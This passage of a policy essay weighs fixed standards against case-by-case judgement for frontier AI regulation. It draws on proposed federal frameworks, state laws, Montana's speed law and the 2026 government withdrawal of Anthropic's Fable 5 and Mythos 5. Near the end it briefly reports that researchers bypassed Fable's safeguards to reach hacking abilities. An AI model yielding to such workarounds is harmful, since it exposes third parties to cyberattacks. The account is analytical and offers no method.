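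A safety commitment helps only if it is hard to take back, and companies can rewrite their own safety policies. In its policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation accused each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and argued that no external standard had prevented this. The accusation doesn't name the developers, but elsewhere the group lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the leading three.

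Governments can also change their minds, as the NRC did over ALARA. But the agency had to publish and explain its proposal, so opponents could object before anything changed. An official deciding a single case can yield to pressure with much less public notice.

Fixed standards keep bad requirements in place along with good ones. A developer that drops a safety commitment may be giving in to competition, or it may have learned that the measure didn't work. An outsider who sees only the change can't always tell which. A binding standard would prevent both kinds of change until the regulator had reviewed them. That delay is worthwhile if developers often weaken commitments under pressure and early requirements are rarely mistaken.

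### A proposal for frontier AI

The most detailed recent case for binding federal standards is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the same group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, published in 2026. The proposed standards would cover any developer that has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps developers use to measure computing power. The group expects only a handful of companies to qualify. The main provisions assign responsibilities as follows.

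| What would bind | Who would write it | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks | The regulator, on a fixed cycle, using evidence from developers, government technical staff and independent researchers | Government examiners, who could never delegate the judgement that a framework is adequate |
| The safety framework itself | Each developer | Government examiners at first, and later perhaps private verifiers with government accreditation |
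| Quarterly reports on how far AI has automated the developer's own research | Developers, in categories that Congress sets and the regulator fills in | The regulator, or a private verifier acting for it |
| Emergency orders to halt work on a model or recall it | Senior officials in offices named by law | A court, if the government wants an order to last beyond 72 hours |

Each framework would have to cover five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are good enough. It would also state which results require a response, when it would tell the government, and under what conditions it would stop development or release. These duties would apply to models a company uses only internally as well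 as to those it sells.

The regulator could raise the minimum standards in each cycle but could not reduce the public's protection. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of the others. The scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

This would address the commitment problem directly, because a developer could no longer lower its own safety standard below the federal minimum. The proposal does less to settle questions of value. It sets out how a regulator would define adequate safety but doesn't propose an acceptable level of risk. The regulator would still have to make that choice, which is the hardest one, and until it did, "adequate" would be an open-ended legal standard.

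Companies would also get less protection from lawsuits than in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model. Under the blueprint, compliance would give a company neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. Refusing full immunity fits their conclusion, since a careless developer of a very dangerous model could easily do more harm than good. But their analysis still supports reducing damages for companies that comply, if court errors were deterring safe projects. The blueprint offers no such reduction, although a court might still treat compliance as evidence of care.

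In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, comparing AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all have clear federal rules. The comparison supports federal oversight better than it supports fixed standards, because the US government also reviews each new drug individually before anyone may sell it.

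Other groups have called for federal standards. In September, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, signed a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. After the November elections, the technology policy group Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

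### When only a few companies are involved

Kaplow's argument favours fixed standards when there are many similar cases, and whether frontier AI has many depends on what counts as a case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it. That gives perhaps five cases if each developer counts as one, but many more if each examination does, because the group's blueprint calls for examinations throughout a model's life. Examinations of different risks can't all share one standard, however, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons reveals little about whether it will evade human control.

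If examiners check five developers four times a year for one kind of risk, they handle 20 cases a year. Using the earlier figures, a standard that lasted only one year would fall one case short of justifying the work of setting it, even if it fit every case perfectly. A regulator that had to write a new standard from scratch every year would therefore do better to judge each case individually.

But revising a standard may cost much less than writing the first one. If each annual revision costs $400,000 and poor fit costs $20,000 per case, the standard saves 20 × $29,000 = $580,000 a year. The regulator loses $420,000 on the first version and gains $180,000 on each revision, so it is ahead overall by the third revision. A standard can therefore be worth writing even for a small number of developers, provided the regulator can keep most of it from one year to the next.

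A standard could also save less per case for AI than for radiation. An inspector can read a dose off a meter, but someone checking a developer's safeguards against biological weapons needs nearly the same expertise with a standard as without one. If c and s are close, the standard has to cover many more cases before it is worth setting.

The cost of running the system may matter much less than the quality of the decisions. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to recall. The losses from wrongly blocking a model like that for a month could far exceed the cost of any review, and so could the losses from releasing one that helps somebody build a weapon. L would then be much larger than the other terms in the formula. In that case, a standard is never worthwhile if officials would make better decisions on average without it, but it is worthwhile almost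 immediately, even for five companies, if they would make worse ones.

Having few companies also weakens two of the other arguments. Five developers can each ask the regulator what it expects, so they need a published test less than millions of drivers need a speed limit, though new competitors and investors would still benefit from one. The lobbying argument is weakened more. If the common rule covers only five of the 100 companies in the earlier example, each of the five receives 5 × 1 cent = 5 cents from one more unit of care and still pays 60 cents. All five will lobby for a laxer rule, and the other 95 may not care enough to resist. A standard for frontier developers would therefore need another protection against capture, such as the blueprint's requirement that the regulator use its own judgement instead of adopting the industry's usual practice.

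The commitment argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on having many cases. Even a single developer with a finished model and a competitor close behind is under enough pressure that agreeing on the test beforehand is useful. Because there are so few companies, each one also matters more to the government as a supplier and employer, so officials find it harder to refuse any of them without a standard to cite.

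## The case for combining standards with individual judgement

A standard can give officials something to cite without deciding every case for them. Regulators can set standards for the questions that keep coming up in much the same form and use individual judgement for the rest. The NRC already does this with its dose limits and reactor licences. Regulators still have to work out which questions suit each method, and what to do with a case when nobody knows whether it is safe.

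### Between a rule and a fresh decision

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, looked at how people and institutions avoid deciding every case from scratch. For example, someone on a diet bans dessert, a couple live together before deciding whether to marry, and Congress hands a question about pollution to the EPA. They call the choice of such a strategy a second-order decision. A good strategy keeps down the sum of the effort of deciding and the harm from mistakes. The strategies differ mainly in who makes the effort and when.

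A rule requires nearly all the effort at the start, when it is written. A presumption is looser, because it sets a default that holds until someone shows a good enough reason to depart from it. It can look just like a rule with exceptions, but the two can give different results when information is missing. Suppose a law allows developers to release any new model except one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the tests on a particular model are inconclusive. An official who applies this as a rule with an exception has no ground for either allowing the release or forbidding it. A presumption in favour of release would allow it, while a presumption against release, the kind behind safety cases, would block it. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so whether the law presumes for or against release may matter more than how precisely it describes the danger.

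Presumptions also leave room for reasons nobody foresaw, but someone has to review them. A common arrangement is a strict environmental rule with a waiver for special circumstances. The waiver corrects some of the rule's mistakes, but every request takes work. The illustrative figures used earlier for the break-even formula show when that work is worth doing. Applying the standard to a case costs $1,000, an individual decision costs $50,000, and poor fit costs an average of $20,000 a case. Suppose all the poor fit comes from one case in ten, where the standard does $200,000 of damage, and officials judge every request correctly.

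| Arrangement | Average cost per case, leaving out the cost of writing the standard |
|---|---|
| Standard with no waiver | $1,000 + $20,000 = $21,000 |
| Waiver, and only the ill-fitting tenth apply | $1,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $6,000 |
| Waiver, and four in ten apply, including all the ill-fitting cases | $1,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $21,000 |
| Waiver, and everyone applies | $1,000 + $50,000 = $51,000 |
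| Individual decisions only | $50,000 |

The waiver saves a great deal if only the companies it is meant for apply. The saving disappears once four in ten companies apply, and if all of them do, the regulator would do better without a standard.

A waiver helps only when a standard restricts a safe model, because no company asks for a stricter requirement than the one it already meets. The regulator needs a separate power to act against an individual model that meets the standard but is still dangerous.

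Delegation moves the work of deciding to someone else. A legislature may delegate because it lacks the knowledge to decide, because its members can't agree, or because they want another body to take the blame. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think delegation makes sense when there is a competent and trustworthy delegate. But it can also leave value judgements to unelected experts, and the delegate still has to choose between rules and individual decisions. Congress gave power to both the Internal Revenue Service, which likes to write rules, and the National Labor Relations Board, which avoids them whenever it can.

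The last strategy is to take small, reversible steps and leave the larger question for later. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner ran computer experiments in which people tried to solve the problems of an imaginary region through measures such as drilling wells and improving the care of cattle. Most participants eventually caused a disaster because they didn't foresee how one change would affect everything else. The few who succeeded moved in small steps that they could undo. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, provided the steps really are reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

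An institution can also mix these strategies, for instance by writing a rule for some cases and delegating the others.

### Why no single design is best

Regulators of dangerous industries have combined fixed standards with case-by-case judgement for decades. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by the US National Academies' Transportation Research Board, covers how the United States and Canada regulate pipelines, and how the United States, Britain and Norway regulate offshore oil and gas. The US pipeline safety agency sponsored the study to get advice on "prescriptive" and "performance-based" regulation, but its committee found that people used both labels inconsistently.

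*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the second chapter of the National Academies committee's study, replaces the labels with two distinctions. The first is between requirements to use some means and requirements to achieve some result. The second is between requirements aimed at one contributor to a problem and those aimed at the whole problem. The US road safety agency, for example, addresses crashes piece by piece, with hundreds of standards for lights, brakes and other features. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a carmaker's whole fleet and lets the company choose the engines and body shapes. The table adds AI examples to the committee's own.

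| Aimed at | Requires a means | Requires a result |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor to the risk | Install a particular type of valve. *AI: train models by a named method.* | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit. *AI: resist a set share of attempts to get round the safeguards.* |
| The risk as a whole | Run a safety management programme. *AI: write and follow a safety framework.* | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. *AI: pay for any harm a model causes.* |

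The limit on emissions is a performance standard. A company can comply fully with the safety management programme and still have an accident, so the programme isn't a performance standard, although people often call it "performance-based" because it leaves companies so much freedom.

Offshore drilling shows why regulators add management programmes to narrow requirements. Before 2010, US rules were mostly narrow requirements aimed at particular faults. As rigs became more varied and complex, more of the danger came from how equipment and people interacted on each rig, which no general list of requirements could cover. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers, the United States also required each operator to have a system for finding and managing its own risks. The committee found that regulators in all four countries used narrow requirements for well-known dangers and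 management programmes for the rest.

It does not name a best design because the same design can work well or badly depending on its details, the hazard, the companies and the regulator. A limit on results, which is meant to give companies flexibility, gives them none if only one technology can meet it. A management programme suits a large pipeline company with its own safety engineers, but small operators complained that they couldn't tell what the regulator expected and didn't have the specialists to work it out. The burden of proof also varies. European offshore regulators make a company show that its safety plan is adequate before work starts, whereas American regulators generally have to show that a plan is inadequate. The same choice of presumption arises when a test of an AI model is inconclusive.

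There is little evidence about how well management programmes work. The only study the committee knew of that could support a causal claim was by Lori Bennear of Duke University, who compared over 30,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants in states that required pollution prevention plans cut their toxic emissions by about 30 percent relative to plants elsewhere, but after six years the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Norway's offshore regulator estimates that the likelihood of a major accident has halved in a decade, although nobody can tell how much of that is due to its rules. Bennear's evidence is stronger, but it concerns pollution, which plants can measure every year, while catastrophes are too rare to track that way. If the effect fades for AI developers as it did for factories, someone will need to keep checking that legally required safety frameworks still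 change what companies do.

### Choosing how specific a requirement should be

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for deciding how specific each requirement on frontier AI should be. At one end of its scale are high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which are equivalent to open-ended legal standards. At the other end are specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular testing protocol. Each requirement is placed on the scale separately, since one law can contain both principles and rules.

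Four questions set a limit on how specific a requirement should be:

1. How well do people understand the risks?
2. Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
3. How important is legal certainty?
4. How closely do the companies' incentives match the regulator's goal?

The case for specific rules is stronger when the risks are well understood, the remedy is clear and certainty is very important. If the companies have poor incentives, the regulator needs either specific rules or close oversight.

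Someone then has to supply the detail. It could be the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Four more questions help to choose among them:

1. Who has the expertise and the information?
2. How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
3. How closely do each body's incentives match the goal?
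4. Can the body that delegates the work oversee the one that does it?

Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper of 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Abstract | Developers, who know best how to bring out a model's abilities |
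| Reporting and sharing information | Quite specific | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society |
| Security, including protection against theft of the model | In the middle | Regulators and technical bodies, drawing on national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; technical bodies and companies for more of the rest |
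| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards can be adapted | Technical bodies, with help from companies |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, though access for outside researchers could be more specific | Government institutes for priorities; companies, academics and civil society for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Technical bodies for objectives; developers for methods |
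| Controls and audits of training data | Abstract | Mainly developers, though technical bodies could recommend practices |

Most of the practices were judged better suited to abstract requirements than to specific ones. The recommendation was therefore to start with high-level principles, oversee developers closely and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements would become more specific as good practices emerged and officials learned more.

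American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and relied more on broad principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. The early regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed nuclear technology first. AI developers, by contrast, know more than their regulators, which is a reason to let them propose the methods at first.

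The recommendation depends on several assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that officials find it much easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for them. This is plausible when a company submits a complete argument, but the people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to supply parts of the argument themselves. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that poor incentives could be a reason to choose either principles or rules. A company that puts profit first might interpret a broad principle in its own favour, or follow a detailed rule to the letter while ignoring its purpose.

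### Model testing in 2026

Some of the answers have changed since 2024, including those on tests for dangerous capabilities. People now understand some of these dangers better than others. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that frontier models already posed challenges for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. He expected some problems with control to become clear only over time. A requirement to test for hacking skills could therefore be more specific than one to test for loss of control.

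It is less clear which tests would make anyone safer. A law that required DeepMind's tests and set a pass mark would have given the public false assurance, because the results were weak evidence about Gemini in actual use.

Legal certainty has become more important. Axios reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that after the June export order, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models without an established protocol. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first gave GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. The companies' incentives have hardly improved, since Hassabis himself describes the industry as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race.

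Fixed standards and case-by-case judgement conflict if testing has to be a single requirement, but the testing procedure and the tests can be set separately. A law could state now which developers must submit a model, how long before release they must do so, how long the reviewers have and who makes the decision. None of these rules depends on knowing which tests work, so the tests could stay open to revision.

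The second set of questions leads to the same conclusion. Congress can set a procedure, because that shouldn't need to change often. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, which is too fast for legislation and probably for a technical body that needs consensus. A regulator or a specialist institution could keep up, especially now that outsiders are gaining experience, as METR has since October through its access to Anthropic. Developers would still have to explain how to get the best performance from their models in a test. But they benefit from easy tests, so they shouldn't make the final decisions about testing, and Congress should be able to take the job back from an institution that lets them.

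### State laws and current proposals

The state laws already divide the work in roughly this way. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. Illinois's law also takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

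These laws are specific about reporting and leave the content of the safety policy largely to the developer, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended. They provide less of the close oversight that was supposed to accompany that freedom. Illinois's auditors should help, though it is easier to check whether a company follows its framework than whether the framework is good enough. The fines may not worry a large company. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

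Hassabis would start with individual reviews and later turn them into a standard. A new body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government, would choose benchmarks that define a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body's testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Other models would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

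Because the plan moves in small steps, the body could discover that a test is useless before anyone's product depends on passing it, and developers would have time to get used to the process. The plan's weakest point is the change from voluntary to mandatory, because Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that the protocol was ready or what evidence would be enough. Companies that preferred the voluntary stage could keep delaying the change by finding more flaws in the tests. It would help to make passing mandatory on a set date unless the body showed that the protocol was still unreliable.

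The body would also need a large staff. Outsiders spent four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. Doing that work in 30 days would take four people working full time, and a model with three such cases would need 12. Industry could pay for them, but that could make the body reluctant to fail a model. A board with a majority of independent members, which Hassabis told Axios he wanted, would offer some protection against this.

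Revising the tests every quarter would be expensive too. With the earlier figures, each revision costs $400,000 and a standard saves $29,000 per case, so a revision has to cover 14 cases to pay for itself. Five companies that each released one model a quarter would provide only five cases. Revising this often would therefore be worthwhile only if it prevented bad decisions, since it wouldn't save money on reviews.

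Hassabis said that other leading developers broadly agreed with him and that the signals from the administration were "very positive", though this is his own account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a government agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. They mainly disagree about who should hold the authority. An industry-funded body could probably hire experts faster, but a government agency would find it easier to refuse a company because it wouldn't depend on that company for funding.

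The main bills in Congress are closer to Amodei's version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
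|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | The developer decides how to make its models safe |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The developer decides how to make its models safe |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer decides, and an auditor checks |
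| Hassabis's plan | Proposed in July 2026 | Voluntary review before release, later a compulsory pass | The new body picks the tests and the definition of a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Not law | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator decides which models are dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Not law | Approval before the release of any advanced model | The regulator decides whether to approve each model |
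| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The government decides whether to block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

The bills differ most in what would happen after an inconclusive test. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays unreleased until it is approved. Where the developer needs no approval but the government can block a release, the model can go ahead unless officials act. Officials face more pressure when they have to block a popular product than when they haven't yet approved it. But a slow or overcautious regulator does more damage under the MONITOR Act, because every model has to wait for approval.

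The SAFE AI Act combines the most methods. Evaluators inside the companies would give the government the information it lacks, and liability would cover harms nobody thought to test for. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

### Does discretion undo the standard?

The main objection to all these mixtures is that every exception and every power to act in a special case brings back the uncertainty that a standard was meant to remove. A developer that has met each published requirement still can't be sure of releasing its model if an official may block it anyway. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit concede that small steps can lead to disaster when people can no longer predict what the law requires. They also describe the worst combination, which is to do a lot of work in advance and then a lot more on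 every case, and give Hamlet and dysfunctional governments as examples. A regulator would be doing the same if it spent years on a standard and then had to grant or refuse an exception for every developer.

Schuett and colleagues reply that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, because there are only a handful of them and they are worth billions. They probably can, but the uncertainty affects others too. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, its customers lost access to them. A smaller company hoping to reach the frontier would be in much the same position as the small pipeline operators, who couldn't tell what their regulator wanted.

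A more convincing reply is that a regulator can limit its discretion without giving it up. It can set a deadline for each decision and state what happens if the deadline passes. It can also list the grounds on which it may block a model that has met the standard, such as new evidence of a specific danger, and require a senior official to sign the order. A developer would still face some risk of refusal, but unlike Anthropic in June, it would know when to expect a decision and what kind of evidence could change it.

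Exceptions can also turn into rules over time, as Korobkin described for courts and unheated apartments. If the regulator explains why it refused one model and treats that reason as binding in later cases, the next developer can take it into account when designing a model. For this to work, the regulator has to publish its reason, which is difficult when the evidence could help someone build a weapon or help a competitor catch up. But the regulator can usually withhold the test results and still say which danger it found and how strong the evidence had to be.

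## Do standards make regulation more predictable?

Published reasons help the next developer only if later officials follow them. A company planning a product wants to foresee the regulator's decision, get the same decision whichever official handles the case, and find the requirement still in force when the product is ready. All three are called predictability, but a company can have one without the others. It may know how one inspector decides cases, while another would decide them differently. Officials may all apply a numerical limit the same way, but a company can't plan a reactor around that limit if legislators change it every year.

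Firms can sometimes predict how the law will apply to them without a numerical limit. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near people's homes. If the law allows dumping where it is reasonable, the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives before it can guess what a court would decide. That is probably more work than learning a moderately complicated rule. But if "reasonable" means whatever other firms in the industry do, the manufacturer only has to look at its competitors, which may be easier than learning the rule.

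### Montana's speed law

In 1955 Montana passed a law that required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, by the local radio station 930 KMPT, a national limit of 55 miles an hour took effect in 1974, and Montana returned to its old law in 1995 after the national limit ended. For the next few years, cars had no numerical limit in daytime. Drivers had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

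The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes how this worked for one driver. At about eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with curves, no shoulders and some frost damage. The patrolman considered 85 unsafe there and ticketed him, but gave no opinion about what speed would have been safe. Two juries in turn found Stanko guilty.

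When the case reached the state's highest court, the justices asked Montana's attorney general what speed would have been lawful, and he couldn't give a number. One justice then asked how fast someone could drive a new car with good brakes, on a clear day and a dry road with light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. He answered, "It depends." He also confirmed that about 190 officers were enforcing the law on the road, each using their own judgement, with no guidelines on when a speed became a violation.

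The court voted four to three to strike down the speed provision as unconstitutionally vague. The majority objected that drivers had no fair notice of what was illegal, and that the law left a basic question of policy to individual officers and juries because the legislature had listed factors without saying how to weigh them. Justice Regnier, in dissent, thought 85 was plainly too fast for a road where a farm vehicle might appear beyond the crest of a hill. The judges had the same testimony and couldn't agree on whether Stanko's speed was clearly illegal, which tends to support the majority's point that ordinary drivers lacked fair notice.

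Chief Justice Turnage replied that Montanans had apparently understood the law for 43 years. For about 21 of those years, though, they also had the national speed limit to guide them.

The legislature adopted numerical limits in 1999. These defined speeding, but drivers still couldn't know exactly when an officer would stop them. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who had driven under both systems. Under the old law, he adjusted his speed to the conditions and hoped the troopers agreed with his judgment. After the state set a limit of 75, he treated it as a minimum, even at night or in the rain. One driver's recollection is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a numerical limit can make the law clearer while leading some drivers to pay less attention to danger.

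Road deaths don't show whether the change was a good idea. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* lists 215 deaths in 1995, 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997 and at least 223 in 1998, with no steady trend. The highway patrol also thought the unusual law was attracting tourists who wanted to drive fast, which would have changed the traffic. Deaths measure safety rather than predictability, and a predictable speed limit could still be dangerous.

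Montana also changed its numerical speed limit more than its open-ended provision. Apart from a minor edit to its gendered language, the legislature left the open-ended provision alone from 1955 until the court struck it down. The numerical limit went from 55 mph to no limit to 75 mph between 1974 and 1999. A driver who cared mainly about the text of the law staying the same would have preferred the open-ended provision, but what it required on a given road could still vary from one officer to the next. The court cited no figures on how much it varied.

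### When more detail makes inspectors disagree

In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite found that Australian nursing-home inspectors applied vague standards more consistently than American inspectors applied detailed ones. The Americans worked with more than 500 federal requirements, many of them quite specific. The Australians had 31 broad standards, which covered matters as hard to measure as whether a home felt homelike. This finding conflicts with the Montana case, which suggests that officials will agree more if legislators give them more precise instructions.

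They attributed this to how inspectors work. Nobody can keep 500 requirements in mind while walking round a nursing home. Inspectors tend to look for the ones they remember or care about, so two teams can visit the same home and cite it for different things. When inspectors notice a problem, they may have to choose among several requirements that fit it. With only 31 standards, an Australian team could consider every one on every visit and discuss the evidence before agreeing on a rating. Each American requirement might have been clearer on its own, but the American inspections were less reliable overall.

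The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of standards, because the two countries also differed in how they trained inspectors and how often homes fought inspectors in court. Inspectors can also agree and still be wrong. And a manager who hasn't met the inspectors may find it hard to plan for a standard like "homelike", even if every team would reach the same verdict.

Still, the Montana and nursing home cases can be reconciled, because they differ in how much officials have to check. An officer enforcing a speed limit checks one number, which a device measures. Five hundred requirements are harder to apply consistently, even if each one is as clear as a speed limit. A regulator that wants officials to agree should therefore consider how many things it asks them to check, as well as how precisely it describes each one. This matters for frontier AI, where a list of required tests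 could easily grow with each newly discovered danger.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

In the summer of 2026, the US government decided two cases about frontier models without a numerical threshold or a settled list of standards, and it had only just begun to design a procedure. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order nearly identical to a draft the White House had abruptly postponed in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

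The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump specified that these provisions did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

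A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cyber defence partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials hadn't objected. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next.

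On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

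News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter. "Until further notice", Anthropic would need a licence to give foreigners access, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

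Officials gave their reasons afterwards, mostly through the press. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that Sacks called the order reluctant and denied that it was connected to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic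 linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry, that China might obtain or copy the model's abilities.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

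A third party could check some of the facts in dispute. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that they found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. That favours Anthropic's reading, although the company had given her the report and the government hasn't published its own analysis.

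### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 he let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

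*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the second letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

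Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company said that testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

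Another developer would struggle to learn from this what the government requires. In public, Lutnick said only that his department had evaluated the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. It may have been the new classifier or the promises about future models. Officials had complained so much about Anthropic's attitude that a friendlier phone call on June 12 might have been enough to satisfy them.

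Customers had even less information, because nobody had called them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might be sending requests to the two models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically, and to prepare for similar controls on other models.

### A legal question left open

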